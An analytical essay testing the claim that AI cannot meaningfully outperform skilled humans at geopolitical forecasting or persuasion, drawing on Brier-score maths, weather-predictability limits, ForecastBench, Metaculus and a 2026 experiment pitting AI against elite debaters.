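Better reasoning finds better moves in chess and new proofs in mathematics, but in some other tasks even perfect reasoning can improve results only so far. Nobody can reliably predict a fair coin toss, and even the best salesperson will fail with a customer who has no money. If skilled people are already close to the limit that chance and other people place on their results, a machine can't do much better, however intelligent it is.

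In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people are already near the maximum at many important tasks. They accept that machines are far better than people at chess, which they attribute to speed, but they think speed matters in few other areas. They name two tasks at which they believe people are essentially at the limit. One is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections: "We predict that AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans". They think this is particularly true of teams, "especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

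If they are right, these two tasks have a ceiling just above humans, because the limit applies to every machine and people have nearly reached it. They admit that the prediction is hard to make precise, partly because it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as overconfidence in forecasting or impatience in persuasion.

### Error that no forecaster can avoid

Narayanan and Kapoor call the unavoidable part of a forecaster's error "irreducible error". Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a perfect forecaster gives it exactly 70%. The score is 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't,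 so the expected score is:

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

No other forecast has a better expected score. If an event has a chance p and the forecast is f, the expected score is:

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is the error that no forecaster can avoid, and the second is the error the forecaster adds. Someone who says 60% when the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.22, only 0.01 worse than the 0.21 they could expect if they had said 70%.

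But the chance of an event depends on what you know. Suppose a local newspaper's reporting raises the 70% to 95% in half of such cases and lowers it to 45% in the other half. Someone who reads the newspaper can expect a score of about 0.15 instead of 0.21. So a machine that reads every local paper may be able to reduce error that is irreducible for a person who follows only the national news.

We also can't tell from a score how close a forecaster is to the limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in past tournaments. A perfect forecaster would score about the same if every event had a 91% chance of happening, and so would a poor forecaster who gave 71.5% to events that were certain to happen.

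### How far ahead anyone can see

For some physical systems, we know roughly when a forecast stops being useful. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the starting state grows exponentially. Let e be that error, E the largest error that still leaves a useful forecast, and D the time in which errors double. The forecast is then useful for about this long:

T = D × log₂(E/e)

If we measure the starting state a thousand times more accurately, T grows by D × log₂ 1,000, or about ten doubling times. Another thousand-fold improvement would add about ten more.

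The meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that forecasts of particular storms are useful for about ten days. They thought that measurements ten times more accurate would add up to five days, which implies that forecast errors double about every day and a half. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement would add 15 days, but the real gain would probably be much smaller, because tiny errors, such as a slightly misplaced thundercloud, grow within hours and then spread to larger weather systems. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead.

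A superintelligence with far better instruments than ours might therefore predict a given day's weather about two weeks ahead instead of ten days. That is a real ceiling, and our civilisation is already about two-thirds of the way to it, though only with supercomputers.

Nobody knows whether errors about elections or wars have a doubling time, or how long it would be. The Hindustan Times article describes a 2015 study in which the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues compared superforecasters with regular forecasters. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Regular forecasters were therefore a long way from the limit, and the study doesn't show that superforecasters had reached it.

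### AI systems against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. A program generates "dataset" questions from sources such as share prices and records of armed conflict. "Market" questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events. In 2025 the best AI model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better), and the institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

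It happened slightly sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which searches for news and combines several models' forecasts, was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. In preliminary results for dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters.

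Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the result in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the institute last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. The institute says this too, and planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also noted that those superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better. This matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is particularly about teams. Both points are sound, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer.

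Its other complaint is that the AI systems may just copy the market. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, where 1 would be a perfect match. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that by August none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or machine, had reliably beaten those prices. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. We would see this if market prices were already near the limit of what anyone can know, but also if both had relied heavily on the prices.

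The forecasting site Metaculus has a more recent comparison. Between January and April 2026, ten of its professional forecasters answered 99 questions that AI systems also answered, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the machines. It then combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast and compared the two teams. A score of zero would mean that they did equally well. The machines scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025 they had scored −20.03.

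The AI systems nearly closed the gap with a team of trained people in less than a year. But nine of the ten professionals still did better than every individual AI system on the shared questions. The team of AI systems was behind on yes-or-no questions and ahead on numerical ones, though there were few questions of each type.

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. Hundreds of entrants had predicted things like the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond one ship's passengers. AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that earlier that summer, forecasters on Metaculus had given an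 AI a 15% chance of winning.

The people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, as the Hindustan Times points out. Each Cup also has only about fifty questions, so luck has a large effect on the results.

### Why it is hard to see past parity

Irreducible error makes it difficult to tell whether a machine forecasts better than people. Suppose fifty unrelated events each have a 70% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70% for all of them and Anna says 60%. Anna will still get the better total score about 22% of the time. Reducing that to about 2.5% would take more than 300 such questions. A system that is "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters could therefore be somewhat better or worse than they are.

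A small difference in score can also be worth a lot of money. Suppose a prediction market sells a contract for 60 cents that pays a dollar if an event happens. If the true chance is 70%, a buyer who knows this makes an average profit of 10 cents per contract, or about 17%, even though the market's Brier score is on average only 0.01 worse than that of a 70% forecast.

Some developers of AI forecasters seem to have made money this way. One of the people behind the company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Results like this suggest that market prices could be more accurate on at least some questions. But we hear more about the winners than the losers, and the profits may owe as much to speed as to accuracy, because a program can search hundreds of markets for mistakes that a person wouldn't have time to find. The developer told the blogger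 Scott Alexander that he couldn't do it again because his AI had already taken most of the easy money.

The essay's forecasting prediction has held so far. Most of the evidence shows AI matching trained people, not meaningfully outperforming them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as falsified or soon to be, but it is too early to call the forecasting prediction falsified.

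Alexander treats the prediction as a test of whether the human level is special. If AI systems match the best people and then stop improving, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about other skills too. If the systems keep improving, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably wrong about forecasting and perhaps about much else. In July he expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

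There are reasons to expect AI forecasters to improve further. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who has worked with Preseen, notes that Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. A machine that can do this for every question has more information than any human team has time to gather. He also points out that AI forecasters still can't open some web pages that people can read, which should be fairly easy to fix. He takes this as a sign that they aren't close to their ceiling.

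The tests also cover only some kinds of forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, researchers found about a year earlier that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Forecasts over decades are hard to test. The best forecasters, human and machine, have clearly been below the limit in one area, because year after year they have underestimated how fast AI would improve. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI experts have predicted this better.

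### An experiment with debate champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with some of the most skilled human persuaders available, in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI that argued for the statement, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

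The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, and they had good reason to try hard because they were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

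The table shows how much each group changed people's views, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how far ahead the AI was.

| Persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

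In the first two experiments, the AI moved people by about 13.9 points on average. The highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 points. Among people who initially opposed the statement, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders.

The AI's whole advantage seems to have come from speed. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI produced replies averaging 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because it suggests that an AI may not be able to make a short message much more persuasive than a champion can. But they also argued that speed is irrelevant in most areas, and it mattered in this one.

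There are signs of a maximum somewhat higher up. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, roughly three times the restricted AI's 12, and was about four points more persuasive. If that pattern continued, the next four points would take about 111 claims, or one every eight seconds for 14 minutes. Few readers could take that in, so the limit would come from the audience, and a faster machine couldn't raise it.

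The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Does this test persuasion against self-interest?

People give up nothing by changing their minds about a government policy, so the first three experiments don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The fourth comes slightly closer. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a human canvasser. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

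Losing a few pence barely goes against a person's interests, and Hackenburg and colleagues themselves call the donation low-stakes. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that even giving up a £20 bonus is a weak test, because people often donate to charity voluntarily. A proper test would compare an AI with a skilled con artist at getting people to do something they would badly regret, such as handing their savings to a stranger, but it would be hard to run ethically.

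The experiments weaken the argument behind the prediction. They showed that world-champion debaters were not near the maximum at changing people's views in a short conversation, though before the experiments it would have been just as reasonable to think they were. People may resist much more strongly when their savings are at stake, which could leave both con artists and machines with very low success rates. But we can't assume that the con artists have already found the best approach.

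Even a strict limit on how often a conversation can persuade someone wouldn't limit the total number of people persuaded. Suppose no one, human or machine, can trick more than one person in a thousand. At that rate, a con artist who talks to ten people a day finds a victim about every hundred days, while a program that talks to a million people a day finds a thousand victims a day.

### From single tasks to a general ceiling

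Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about both tasks, the limits would come from particular facts about the world, such as how much voters reveal before an election or how firmly people hold onto their savings. These facts don't limit how well a machine can design a protein or write a program, just as the rules of checkers or noughts and crosses don't limit how well it can play chess.

To get a general ceiling, we would need a similar fact about nearly every task that matters, and people would have to be close to the maximum in each. Narayanan and Kapoor do make a claim of roughly this kind, since they think that machines can leave people far behind in relatively few real-world tasks. But a few tasks can be enough. A machine that was far better than people only at mathematics, programming and chemistry would change the world even if it never predicted an election better than a good team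 of forecasters. (In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they say that the core of their view is how AI affects society, rather than any specific prediction.)

Small gaps in single tasks would also have to stay small when the tasks are combined. They grow over the moves of a chess game, and they can grow without an opponent too. Suppose a project has 20 steps, all of which must succeed. If people get each step right 95% of the time and the best possible performance is 99%, people are close to the maximum at every step. But they would complete the whole project 36% of the time, and the best possible machine would complete it 82% of the time.

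A ceiling just above humans would have to limit cost as well as quality. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. Alexander got one from an AI system in five minutes for $8. A government could buy 1,250 such forecasts for the price of one human forecast, and could check every item in its budget instead of one or two. If human and machine forecasts are equally accurate, accuracy does have a ceiling near the human level, but the machine is still far more useful.

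Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that we should compare AI with people who use AI. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than such people. But this claim is true by definition if every AI counts as a tool that people use. They concede that in chess, a person working with a program can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests. If the same became true of most tasks, people and machines together would perform at the machine's level, which could be far above what people can do alone.

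Finally, a limit on forecasting would hold machines near the human level in general only if they were also no better than people at preparing for events that nobody can foresee. We can't predict the weather on a particular day next year, but we can build houses that withstand any storm that is likely to come. A machine that couldn't predict which virus would cause the next pandemic might still design a vaccine that works against whole families of viruses.
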